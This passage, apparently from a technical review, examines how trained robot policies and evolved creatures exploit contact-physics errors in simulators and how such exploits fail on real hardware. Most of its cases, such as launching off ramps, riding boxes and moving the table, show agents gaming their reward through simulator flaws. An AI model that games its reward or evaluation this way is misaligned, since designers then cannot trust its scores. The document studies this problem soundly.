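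*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by separating the simulation from its gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the result changes with each action or parameter. Most reinforcement learning estimates an improving direction from sampled returns, whereas a differentiable simulator computes the gradient by working backwards through the calculation from the result to the actions.

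Their method, called contacts from distance, computes the motion twice at each step, once with ordinary contact and once with small forces between objects that don't touch. The simulated objects follow the ordinary motion, but the gradient comes from the version with the extra forces:

ẋ = sg(F) + F̃ − sg(F̃)

Here F is the ordinary rate of change of the state x, F̃ is the rate of change with the extra forces, and sg marks a term that the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The two F̃ terms cancel in value, so the state changes according to F. Only the middle term contributes to the gradient, so the gradient is that of F̃.

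This method adds extra forces only when computing the gradient. When a simulated billiard shot misses the target ball, the ordinary gradient is zero, but this method still gives a useful direction in which to change the shot. When Paulus and colleagues let the extra forces act in the simulation itself, a four-legged robot hovered above the ground as if on a foam mat. Confining the forces to the gradient makes hovering impossible, so the policy can't earn reward from it.

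Contacts from distance helped most when the robot would otherwise have missed the object. In one test, a simulated body had to deflect a ball with a racket in one hand and catch it with the other. The only guidance was the distance between the ball and its target. A planner that followed ordinary gradients failed because the ball initially missed both hands, but it succeeded with contacts from distance. The method made little difference when two balls already lay in the hand, because gravity had created the contacts. All these control tests were run in simulation, so they show that planning became easier but not that the movements would work on a real robot.

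### Misleading gradients

Contact can also make a gradient wrong. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, a point moves towards a surface at 1 m/s, without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed. A point that starts slightly higher hits the surface later, so it should end slightly lower.

Suppose the simulator reverses the point's velocity at the first update that finds it below the surface. With a timestep of 2 ms, the point moves 2 mm per step. If it starts 0.1 mm higher, it will usually still reverse at the same update, so its whole path, including the end, is 0.1 mm higher. The final height falls only when the extra height delays the reversal by one step, and then it drops by 4 mm at once. Over a 2 mm range of starting heights, the final height rises gradually by 2 mm and drops once by 4 mm, which gives the correct net fall of 2 mm. The computed gradient includes only the gradual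 rise, so its sign is wrong almost everywhere. A shorter timestep makes the jumps smaller but doesn't change the slope between them.

With soft contacts like MuJoCo's, a shorter timestep corrects the gradient because the contact force changes smoothly with depth, but it takes more computation and memory. Softer contacts would allow longer steps, but Paulus and colleagues warn that they strongly increase the sim-to-real gap. Their software, DiffMJX, extends MJX with a timestep that shrinks when accuracy requires it. At each step, it compares two estimates of the next state and retries with a different timestep if they disagree too much. Unlike contacts from distance, the adaptive timestep changes the simulated motion as well as the gradient. It should also reduce launches caused by a long timestep, though it can't correct a contact whose settings are unrealistic.

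Paulus and colleagues tested their methods on the 550 real cube tosses that Acosta and colleagues used. They estimated the cube's side length by adjusting it until the simulated tosses matched the recorded ones. Without contacts from distance, MJX's estimate stalled or improved very slowly when the first guess was 60 or 140 mm instead of the true 100 mm. Adding them solved that problem, and the variable timestep made the estimate more accurate.

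A wrong gradient pushes the policy towards lower return, so the policy usually fails in the simulator too. An exploit raises the simulated return, and a more accurate gradient could lead the policy to it faster. Deep overlap may be a special risk, because Paulus and colleagues found that it produces very large gradients. Their planner limits the size of each gradient and keeps the best of the 32 plans it tries, since the cost sometimes rises from one plan to the next. Choosing the best-scoring plan will also preserve a launch if the simulator rewards it.

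### Why many policies miss an available artifact

Muratore and colleagues write that any optimisation method will automatically exploit a simulator's imperfections, but their proof covers only the best possible policy for the sampled simulators, which training rarely finds. In their experiments, policies trained on one set of simulators sometimes scored lower on that set than a policy trained on another. Training may therefore never find a policy that exploits a given artifact, even if exploiting it would earn a large reward.

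Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, show that the design of the training environment strongly affects what a policy learns. They trained simulated walkers in Bullet, with ten runs per experiment. On a two-legged walker, they varied the survival bonus, a reward for each moment the walker has not fallen. With no bonus, the policy tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance without taking a step. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking. A policy that stands still won't discover an error in sliding friction, even if exploiting that error would make it much faster.

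Starting poses and motor strength also affect which artifacts a policy finds. A two-legged walker trained from nearly identical starting poses scored about 2,460 from similar poses but less than 10 from the widest range of poses. Its behaviour covered only a small part of what the simulator allows, so it could have missed many artifacts elsewhere. Reda and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which walkers with weaker motors got stuck in poor solutions more often and, below a certain strength, failed to walk at all. Weaker motors would also press objects less deeply into each other.

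Reda and colleagues didn't test for contact artifacts, so their results support the counterargument only indirectly. The same design choices can also make an exploit easier to find. Strong motors, for example, help a policy discover how to walk, but Reda and colleagues warn that they also tend to produce unnatural movement.

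## Recorded cases of policies exploiting contact physics

Training sometimes produces policies that exploit these artifacts. The earliest well-known cases date from 1994 and come from evolutionary search, which tests a population of candidates, copies the highest scorers with random changes, and repeats. The score is called fitness and plays the same role as the return in reinforcement learning. The evidence for the known cases is video or researchers' own descriptions, rather than a comparison of the reward for a behaviour before and after someone corrected the physics. In several of these cases, the contact physics wasn't at fault.

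### Evolved creatures

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways his creatures cheated. Sims co-wrote the paper, so the account is first-hand, though it appeared 24 years after the experiments.

The first exploit appeared when Sims was selecting creatures for jumping. Some learned to strike the corners of two of their own body parts together. At a certain angle, this triggered an error in the collision code that added energy, where a real collision between two blocks would lose it, and the creatures were thrown into the air.

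In the second exploit, which didn't involve contact, creatures selected for swimming twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator's basic Euler integration accumulated errors. These errors propelled them through the water at impossible speeds. As with the block launched from a stiff spring, the timestep was too long for the motion. Sims fixed both faults. His published simulator used a more accurate integrator and shortened the timestep when a new overlap grew too deep. He warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. In the notes to his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) also mentions outtakes of unexpected cheating but doesn't identify the tricks.

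The clearest contact exploit in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from Nick Cheney's work on soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer timesteps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the timestep long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground between collision checks. The force that corrected the overlap made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

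If the ground acted like the penalty spring described earlier, doubling the timestep would make such a push four times as large, because it would double both the depth at first contact and the time for which the engine applied the resulting force. The search run by Cheney's team could lengthen the timestep by changing the robot's body, which a policy for a fixed robot normally cannot do. The team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed the timestep formula.

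Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe a similar risk in a commercial engine. In 1999 and early 2000 they rebuilt Sims's system on MathEngine, which used Baumgarte stabilisation, and ran it with a 50 ms timestep. They rewarded creatures for moving. Some evolved movements with forces too large for the engine to resolve at that timestep, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped simulating any creature that reached extreme speeds or triggered too many engine warnings. An exploding creature can cover a lot of ground, so these checks may have prevented an exploit, but the explosions alone don't show that any creature gained fitness from them.

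Both researchers worked for MathEngine's maker at the time, which makes their criticism of the engine more credible. They also found weaknesses in other engines and concluded that evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into them.

Other cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection are harder to attribute to contact. During the development of NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolved characters consistently learned to use a little-known bug in the Torque game engine to wiggle up vertical walls. The bug could have been in the collision code or in the way the engine moved characters. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft on a carrier deck. It produced forces so large that the stored number overflowed to zero, and the simulator scored this as perfectly gentle braking. The fault was in the computer arithmetic, so better contact physics wouldn't have helped.

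### Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each agent was a sphere that could push itself horizontally, turn, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned a reward.

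The hiders and seekers learned strategies that did not require faulty physics. The hiders built shelters from boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders then locked the ramps in place at the edge of the arena.

Two other uses of the ramps did look like physics exploits. The technology site Packt Hub lists them among the behaviours that surprised the researchers. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, so the seekers couldn't use them to get in. Some seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward. OpenAI writes in its post about the project that agents often find unintended ways to exploit their environment or its physics engine. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. They refer readers to the post for videos but don't report how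 often either ramp trick occurred or how much reward it brought.

The removal of the ramps is the stronger case because the description explicitly attributes it to contact physics. The mechanism is uncertain, but a hard push may have forced the ramps through the arena's walls, as can happen with any thin wall.

The seekers' launch is harder to classify. An agent that pushes itself sideways against a slope will slide up it even under correct physics, and these agents could keep pushing without touching the ground. Steady pressure also would not easily produce a strong launch with MuJoCo's default contact settings. By the exit-speed formula given earlier, an agent would need a load of about 12,000 newtons per kilogram of its mass to leave a surface at 4.4 m/s, the speed needed to rise 1 metre. Different contact settings, a long timestep or the agents' unusual way of moving probably contributed.

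Box surfing, the best-known trick from the project, exploited the agents' movement action rather than contact physics. A seeker climbed onto a box, grabbed it and pushed itself towards the hiders' shelter, carrying the box along. A person would have to push against something outside the box to do this, but the movement action applied a force to the agents without requiring them to push against anything, whether or not they were on the ground. The contact solver only transmitted that force to the box. An accurate solver would have allowed the same trick, but letting agents push themselves only when standing on the ground would have stopped it.

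Box surfing appeared after about 380 million episodes, or some 90 billion steps. By then, the hiders had been locking up ramps for about 250 million episodes, and the researchers had expected no further strategies. A shorter training run would not have revealed this flaw in the environment.

### The Fetch robot and the moving table

In FetchPush, a MuJoCo task from OpenAI's Gym collection, a simulated Fetch robot arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. According to Krakovna and colleagues' list *Specification Gaming Examples*, one trained arm reached the goal by moving the table instead of the block. The one-sentence entry cites a 2018 bug report by a user named Chopra.

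This worked because of how the task is rewarded. In the current version, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the block has reached the target when it is within 5 cm of it. The default reward depends on that distance, not on how the block got there. The block can therefore reach the target by riding on a moving table, without sliding.

This looks like a modelling mistake rather than a contact artifact, because a real arm that shoved a loose table would move the block too. The simulated table was apparently free to move when it should have been fixed, and the policy exploited this. Anchoring the table would remove the shortcut, but a more accurate contact solver would not. It would be a contact artifact if the model had fixed the table to the floor and the arm had moved it anyway because a soft constraint gave way under the load, but nothing in the one-sentence entry suggests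 this.

O'Reilly's *Hindsight experience replay* repeats a similar story about an anonymous friend's simulated arm, which had to reach a point above a table. The point's position depended on the table, which nobody had anchored, and the policy learned to slam the table. The story adds little evidence because nobody can check it, but it describes the same kind of mistake.

### The walker with hooked legs

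In 2019, a programmer who publishes videos under the name Code Bullet tried to teach a simple two-dimensional figure to walk. Krakovna and colleagues report that the figure hooked its legs together and slid along the ground on its side. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists the engine as Box2D and attributes the motion to "phantom forces" produced when one leg clipped into the other. The behaviour is visible on video, but nobody appears to have measured the forces.

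The overlap between the legs can't explain the sliding by itself, because when an engine pushes two legs apart with equal and opposite forces, the figure's centre of mass stays where it is. The forward push has to come from the ground. A plausible explanation is that the legs shook as the engine repeatedly pushed them apart. If they pressed harder on the ground while moving backward than while moving forward, friction would push the figure forward a little with each shake. Cheney's soft robots may have travelled in a similar way.

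Krakovna and colleagues use the walker to answer the objection that such cases don't matter outside simulators. In their view, the underlying problem is that agents can exploit a designer's false assumptions, and designers make false assumptions about real systems too.

### The gripper that crashed its simulation

In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) describes training a small robot arm to pick up a cube. He adapted an existing task to his own arm in mjlab, a training framework that runs on MuJoCo. The policy moved the gripper close to the cube but never lifted it. Some training runs also crashed because the simulation produced values that were infinite or not valid numbers.

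MuJoCo can save the last 100 timesteps before such a failure. The saved steps showed that parts of the robot were intersecting each other. Frizza had earlier made the gripper's contacts very stiff because he had seen it penetrate other objects too much. He now ended every episode in which the robot intersected itself, which made the crashes rarer but didn't stop them. Further recordings showed the gripper squeezing the block against the robot's base until the block shot out at high speed.

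Frizza traced the deep penetration partly to the gripper's collision shape. When he replaced its detailed mesh with a plain box, the contacts worked much better. He also switched to MuJoCo's round friction cone and raised the impratio setting to reduce slipping. He could then return the contact stiffness to MuJoCo's defaults, and the crashes became very rare. The policy learned to lift the cube only after he loosened the arm's position control, which had been making the arm shake.

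The launched block fits the earlier analysis of contacts that are too stiff for their timestep. Stiffness alone should have slowed the release, so the high speed suggests an error in the time-stepping or the solver, though Frizza doesn't give the settings that would confirm this. The tight position control may have worsened the effect by letting the arm press harder.

The account doesn't show that the policy earned reward by launching the block. The policy may have reached the squeeze by accident while trying to grasp the block, and a crash would have ended any benefit. The recorded states are good evidence of the artifact, but not of an exploit. The account is only anecdotal evidence that training teaches robots to fling objects from surfaces, because it describes one engineer's simulation and doesn't include a count of how often the block shot out. It also concerns an arm, so it can't show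 whether humanoid training has the same problem.

### What the cases have in common

Sorting the cases by what gave the agent its advantage leaves few clear contact exploits:

| Behaviour | Engine | Rewarded | Source of the advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures strike their own corners and fly up | Sims's own | Jumping | Contact artifact | First-hand account |
| Soft robots vibrate across the floor | Soft-body simulator | Locomotion | Contact artifact | Account with video frames |
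| Hiders force ramps out of the arena | MuJoCo | Staying hidden | Contact artifact | Developers' report |
| Seekers launch themselves from ramps | MuJoCo | Seeing the hiders | Uncertain, perhaps partly contact | Developers' report |
| Seekers ride on boxes | MuJoCo | Seeing the hiders | Force applied from nowhere | Developers' report and videos |
| Walker slides on hooked legs | Box2D | Walking | Contact artifact | Video |
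| Arm moves the table | MuJoCo | Block at the target | Table left loose | One-sentence entry |
| Gripper squeezes a block until it shoots out | MuJoCo | Lifting a cube | Contact artifact, but no known gain in reward | First-hand account with recorded states |

In the clear cases of contact exploitation, the agent could repeatedly cause the faulty contact through its own movements. The rewards depended on position, movement or visibility, and did not restrict the forces involved. As described earlier, training can reinforce an artifact under these conditions.

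Three of the cases involve contact between parts of the same body: Sims's jumpers, the hooked walker and Frizza's arm. A robot can always make this kind of contact, even in an empty scene, and designers who concentrate on the floor and the objects may overlook it.

People noticed most of these behaviours because they looked absurd. A walking policy that gained 5 percent in speed from slightly excessive friction would just look like a good one. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent launches and strange gaits, and omit exploits that look like ordinary skill.

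### How common exploits are

The existing collections don't show how often policies exploit contact physics. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments the people on those lists had run without finding an exploit, so the 90 submissions can't be used to calculate a rate.

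Selective reporting could make exploits seem more or less common than they are. Entertaining failures spread widely, which makes exploits seem common. But Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat such behaviour as an obstacle, fix the bug and leave it out of the paper. If 50 of 1,000 projects meet an exploit and one in ten of those reports it, the literature contains five cases. It would also contain five if 500 projects met one and one in a hundred of those reported it.

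Adding up the cases in different collections doesn't help much, because the collections overlap. At least a dozen entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* come from Lehman and colleagues, including Sims's creatures and Cheney's soft robots. The list also covers far more than contact physics. Many of the roughly 60 examples it held in 2020, like the flipped Lego brick, involve a faulty reward. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution. If so, counting every surprise would greatly overstate the number due to contact physics.

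Older cases may also be a poor guide to current training. Engines have improved, and several of the exploits above depended on bugs that have since been fixed. Training algorithms have improved too, and Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

To get a usable estimate of how often policies exploit contact artifacts, researchers would have to choose trained policies without knowing how they behave, then test each one for reliance on those artifacts. If they tested 100 policies and found no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The estimate would apply only to the engines, tasks and training methods in the sample.

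## What happens when the policy leaves its simulator

The exploits in the previous section all took place in simulators. On a real robot, the same movements would not produce the force or grip that earned the reward.

### How an exploit fails on hardware

Suppose a policy has learned in simulation to launch a block by pressing it into the table. On a real table, the block stays where it is. In training, the block always flew off within a few milliseconds, so training never included a hand still pressing on the block half a second later. The policy will still output an action, but training hasn't shaped that action. The arm might push harder, or reach into the air for a block that is still on the table. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running a policy that exploits simulator errors can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

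Losing grip that existed only in simulation has a similar effect. If a gripper holds a 0.5 kg object between two fingers, and an artifact raises the friction coefficient from a real 0.5 to 1.0, each finger must squeeze with at least 2.5 N in simulation but 4.9 N in reality. A policy trained with a penalty for effort may settle on 3 N. Real friction then supports only 3 N of the object's 4.9 N weight, so the object slides down 2 cm in the first 0.1 seconds and nearly 8 cm in 0.2 seconds. A policy that acts every 50 milliseconds makes about four decisions in those 0.2 seconds. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows false grip of this kind in a simulated benchmark, where a drill hung from one finger of a fully open gripper.

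Smaller errors accumulate because each one changes the policy's next observation and therefore its next action. If a walking policy has a 0.1 percent chance per decision of entering a state it can't handle, and makes 50 decisions a second, it has a 39 percent chance of doing so within ten seconds and 95 percent within a minute.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies trained in rebuilt versions of a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the learned simulator, but in all 80 episodes outside it. In the learned simulator, their states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy. The recordings contained no falls, so the network had no examples from which to predict one. The errors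 came from the network rather than a contact solver, but training had again led the policies to situations where the simulator was too favourable.

### Failures without an exploit

The box pusher from the first section failed because of a friction error that it hadn't exploited. Errors outside the contact model can also make a policy fail. *SKooP* (2026) moved walking policies from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym gives motor rotors no inertia by default, which caused failure in MuJoCo. With a small rotor inertia, none of the reported runs failed, but the robot followed turning commands less accurately.

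An exploit makes the simulated score too high, but an ordinary error can make it too high or too low, so a score that is too high is only weak evidence of an exploit. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired simulated episodes with real ones for several robot-arm policies. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only on the real robot. The difference was largest for two policies on tasks involving a bin, where one of them succeeded in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. The paper attributes the low real scores on these tasks largely to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away.

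### From one physics engine to another

A sim-to-sim test runs a policy in a different physics engine from the one it was trained in. The test costs less than an experiment on hardware and leaves out sensor noise and worn motors. A policy that exploits an artifact of one engine should earn less reward in an engine without that artifact.

An early study of this kind is Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* They used five standard control tasks and trained 100 policies, each from a different random seed, for every combination of task, engine and learning algorithm. They then tested each policy 100 times in every engine that had a version of the task. These are some of the average returns:

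| Task and algorithm | Trained in Bullet: score in Bullet | Trained in Bullet: score in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo: score in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo: score in Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (TD3) | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| Pole on a cart (DDPG) | 175 | 6 | 17 | 105 |
| Double pole on a cart (PPO) | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Four-legged "Ant" (TD3) | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |

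Policies trained in MuJoCo usually kept more of their score when they left their simulator than policies trained in Bullet did. But most of these drops in score probably have nothing to do with contact, because a pole can balance on a cart without touching anything else. In a similar task, policies trained in Bullet averaged 195 out of a possible 200 in Bullet, but only 25.5 in a version that used hand-written equations instead of a physics engine.

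The engines' versions of a task also differed in ways unrelated to physics. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro explain that most of the Ant's observations in the Bullet version were dummy variables, so a policy trained there received inputs in MuJoCo that it had not been trained on. In the second row of the table, policies trained in MuJoCo scored six times higher in Bullet than in MuJoCo, probably because the Bullet version was easier.

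*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* reports a more recent test, in which the robot's feet touched the ground. The researchers trained a walking policy for ANYmal-C, another four-legged robot, in Isaac Lab with PhysX, which took 11 minutes with 4,096 simulated robots. The policy was unstable when they ran it unchanged in MuJoCo. They raised the stiffness of the robot's position control from 40 to 100 and smoothed the policy's commands, so that only about two thirds of a sudden change reached the motors within a tenth of a second.

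With these adjustments, the robot walked for 25 seconds with a similar gait in both engines. The two paths typically differed by 0.41 m along one horizontal axis and 0.46 m along the other. Joint angles typically differed by 4 to 23 degrees, with the largest differences in the hip joints that swing the legs. The force on the right front foot regularly peaked at about 400 N in Isaac Lab and 275 N in MuJoCo.

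The report suggests, without testing it, that a policy may exploit slight give in PhysX's joints. The adjustments apply to the motors and commands, not the ground. The two engines also used separately made robot models, which may account for some of the difference.

Sim-to-sim tests of grasping can leave out the part most open to exploitation. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a policy for grasping mugs from PhysX to Newton. The policy had to approach the handle and touch it from both sides, but a standard procedure then performed the lift, and simplified shapes replaced the finger pads and the handle. A policy that relied on false grip while lifting could have passed. Two engines can also share an artifact. If both load the same mug with the hole in its handle filled in, a policy that pinches the handle as a solid slab will succeed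 in both.

### Simulated contact against recorded contact

Researchers have also compared engines with measurements of real contact. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) recorded a robot arm with 24 motion-capture cameras, then sent the same commands to seven combinations of simulator and engine. Several engines reproduced the arm's own movement well, but the simulations were much less accurate when the arm pushed an 88 g plastic cube.

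The real cube slid 9.8 cm and turned by less than one degree. The simulated cube moved 11.4 cm in MuJoCo and 8.7 cm in one version of Bullet, but in both it tipped over by 90 degrees. In PyBullet, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. Collins and colleagues left most settings at their defaults to see how well a scene works without expert tuning. Some of the error also came from the arm, which reached the cube in a slightly different position in each simulator.

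To test the engines more fairly, Acosta and colleagues in 2021 fitted each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to their recorded cube tosses. The average position error was then 13.5 percent of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9 percent in Bullet and 25.1 percent in MuJoCo, whose contacts were softer and lasted longer. Average orientation errors ranged from 16.5 to 21.7 degrees. All three engines predicted some tosses badly, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

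The best-fitting friction coefficients were 0.10 for Drake, 0.22 for MuJoCo and 0.36 for Bullet, although a tilt test on the real cube and table gave 0.18. The fitted values evidently compensate for other errors in each contact model, so they may be wrong for another motion, such as holding the cube between two fingers. Acosta and colleagues left out Isaac Gym, which was inaccurate on these tosses and in which users couldn't adjust the relevant contact softness at the time.

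Acosta and colleagues recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and simulated the 50 milliseconds around each landing in Drake and MuJoCo. Over a wide range of contact settings, both engines predicted well how quickly the robot's body slowed down. Landings on the back of the foot were harder to predict, and the simulated robot twisted too much. The researchers suggest this happened because the engines applied forces only at points, while a real foot resists twisting over its whole area of contact.

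These studies measure an engine's accuracy on movements that people chose. Training can lead a policy to movements where the engine is wrong, so an engine that predicts 550 ordinary tosses well may still launch the cube when an arm squeezes it. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar argument about a robotic fish. The simple water model suited moderate tail strokes, but an unconstrained policy learned a rapid flutter that the model wasn't calibrated for and the real motor couldn't reproduce.

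### Slipping boxes

*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that turns a large cardboard box with two arms and passes a bar from one place to another. Its method, PGDG, simulates many variations of one human demonstration and trains a policy to imitate a varied set of the successful ones. In the hardest box task, the policy succeeded in 93 percent of simulated attempts and 82 percent of real ones, with 40 attempts in each setting.

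Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure on the real robot. Dai and colleagues attribute the slipping to friction and to the cardboard box, which gives way and becomes rounded at the edges, whereas the simulated box was rigid. They had varied the simulated box's friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2, so if the friction of real cardboard sometimes fell below 0.8, the policy had not been trained for it.

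This explanation is plausible and doesn't require an exploit. The policy imitated successful movements instead of maximising a reward, so it had less opportunity to develop an exploit. But the method keeps movements because they succeed in simulation and then samples more like them, so a movement that succeeded only because the rigid box gripped too well would have stayed in the data. Dai and colleagues don't report a test with measured friction or a softer simulated box, which could have shown how much each contributed. The difference between simulation and reality in the hardest task is also only about four attempts out of 40, which could be chance.

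### Why walking transfers more readily than grasping

Policies trained in simulation now control many real walking robots, but skilled manipulation with robot hands remains difficult. Part of the reason is that the average upward force from the ground over a steady gait must equal the robot's weight in any engine, which limits how wrong the simulated forces can be. The ANYmal-C policy could therefore keep walking even though peak forces on one foot differed by about 125 N between engines. Grip force has no such constraint, because it depends on how hard the policy squeezes and how the engine responds.

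Objects in a hand are also light, so force errors affect their motion more. An error of 1 N changes the acceleration of a 50 kg robot by 0.02 m/s², but that of a 50 g cube by 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity.

Friction matters less when surfaces don't slide. Cassie's feet hardly slipped during the recorded landings, so changing the friction coefficient barely affected Acosta and colleagues' predictions. The tossed cube slid a lot, and its predicted path was sensitive to friction. In Le Lidec and colleagues' quadruped test, the choice of contact model also made little difference on flat ground with good grip. In-hand manipulation often requires the object to slide or roll on the fingertips. A hand that drops its object also usually has to start again, while a walking robot that slips can recover with another step.

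*Closing the Reality Gap* lists further difficulties for hands, including many simultaneous contacts, soft materials and the need to combine touch with joint and visual information. It also describes a five-fingered hand trained entirely in simulation to control its grip force and rotate objects, and both skills worked on the real hand without further training. The paper models the touch sensors and motors carefully, so part of the difficulty with hands may come from sensing and actuation rather than contact physics. Walking policies can also exploit the simulator, especially on slippery ground or when the reward favours speed over a steady gait.

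### What would show that an exploit caused the failure

A researcher who suspects an exploit could remove the artifact from the simulator, retrain with everything else unchanged, and test the old and new policies on the robot. The invented success rates below, in percent, show what different causes might look like:

| Cause of the failure | Old policy, faulty simulator | Old policy, corrected simulator | Old policy, robot | New policy, corrected simulator | New policy, robot |
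|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 95 | 40 | 35 | 80 | 75 |
| Contact error that gave no advantage | 95 | 40 | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Error in the motor model | 95 | 95 | 35 | 95 | 35 |

As with the box pusher, the old policy's lower score under corrected physics doesn't settle whether it relied on the artifact. The score of a new policy trained under the corrected physics helps, since the task may be harder without the exploit. But a solution that doesn't use the artifact may score just as well, and a training run may go badly for other reasons, so the researcher would need several runs. It would also help to remove the artifact just before the suspicious contact in individual episodes and check whether the reward disappears too.

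Zhou and colleagues built a tool that can run this last check. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot places a can in a basket, and PhysX wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm. The correction for this overlap can eject the can at more than 20 m/s. The tool records the commands at every physics step so that it can replay the episode exactly, then changes one setting a tenth of a second before the launch.

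Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 1 m/s, which turned 18 of 21 failed can placements into successes. Making the can ten times heavier fixed 14 of the failures, and adding solver passes fixed 12. As a control, they applied the speed limit briefly in 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

These artifacts mostly hurt the policy, but 19 successful episodes across five tasks also contained one. When these episodes were replayed with the brief limit in place, 10 of the 19 failed. Those 10 successes depended on the artifact, perhaps because a launched object landed back in its container. Nothing suggests that the policy had learned to cause the launches, so these successes look like luck rather than exploits. The replay repeats the recorded commands regardless of what the object does, while a live policy might have adapted when the object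 stayed put.

None of the transfer studies described above ran the full comparison for a contact artifact. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* reports suspected exploitation of the water model but did not test the unconstrained version of its policy on the real fish. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* diagnosed exploitation from the policies' distance to the recorded data, but in a learned simulator. The missing contact experiment would take a reward-trained policy that succeeds in simulation but fails on the robot, and replay its simulated successes with the suspected artifact switched off.

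## What a simulated score can show

Researchers usually test a policy in the same simulator they trained it in, so an exploit raises the test score as well as the training score. Testing with new starting positions or unfamiliar objects may not expose the exploit, because the new episodes use the same contact rule. In most of machine learning, by contrast, fresh test data reveal when a model has only memorised its training examples.

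Exploits can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. Suppose both methods normally produce policies that succeed in 60 percent of attempts, in simulation and on the robot. The second method searches more thoroughly, and in half of its training runs it finds an exploit that raises simulated success to 95 percent and lowers real success to 20 percent. On average, the second method then scores 77.5 percent in simulation and 40 percent on the robot. A simulated benchmark would rank it above the first method, although it performs worse on the robot. A researcher who keeps only the run with the highest simulated score would keep a policy that uses the exploit.

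### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well scores in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, predicted the performance of a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The robot had to reach a point, and its policy was given the point's distance and direction. At each step, the policy could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop it. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the point.

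The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three different layouts, and imported a 3D scan of each layout into Habitat. They tested nine policies, all trained in simulation, on five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

Their measure, the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated scores sᵢ and the real scores rᵢ of the policies:

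SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means a better simulated score does not indicate a better real one. Kadian and colleagues applied the measure to the success rate and to success weighted by path length (SPL), which also rewards short routes.

With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL (success weighted by path length). All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Ranking the policies by simulated SPL put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

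The advantage in simulation came partly from how Habitat handled collisions and partly from how it measured distance. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas LoCoBot's bump sensors make it stop. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even where that line passed through an obstacle, so the measured path could be shorter than any route a real robot could take.

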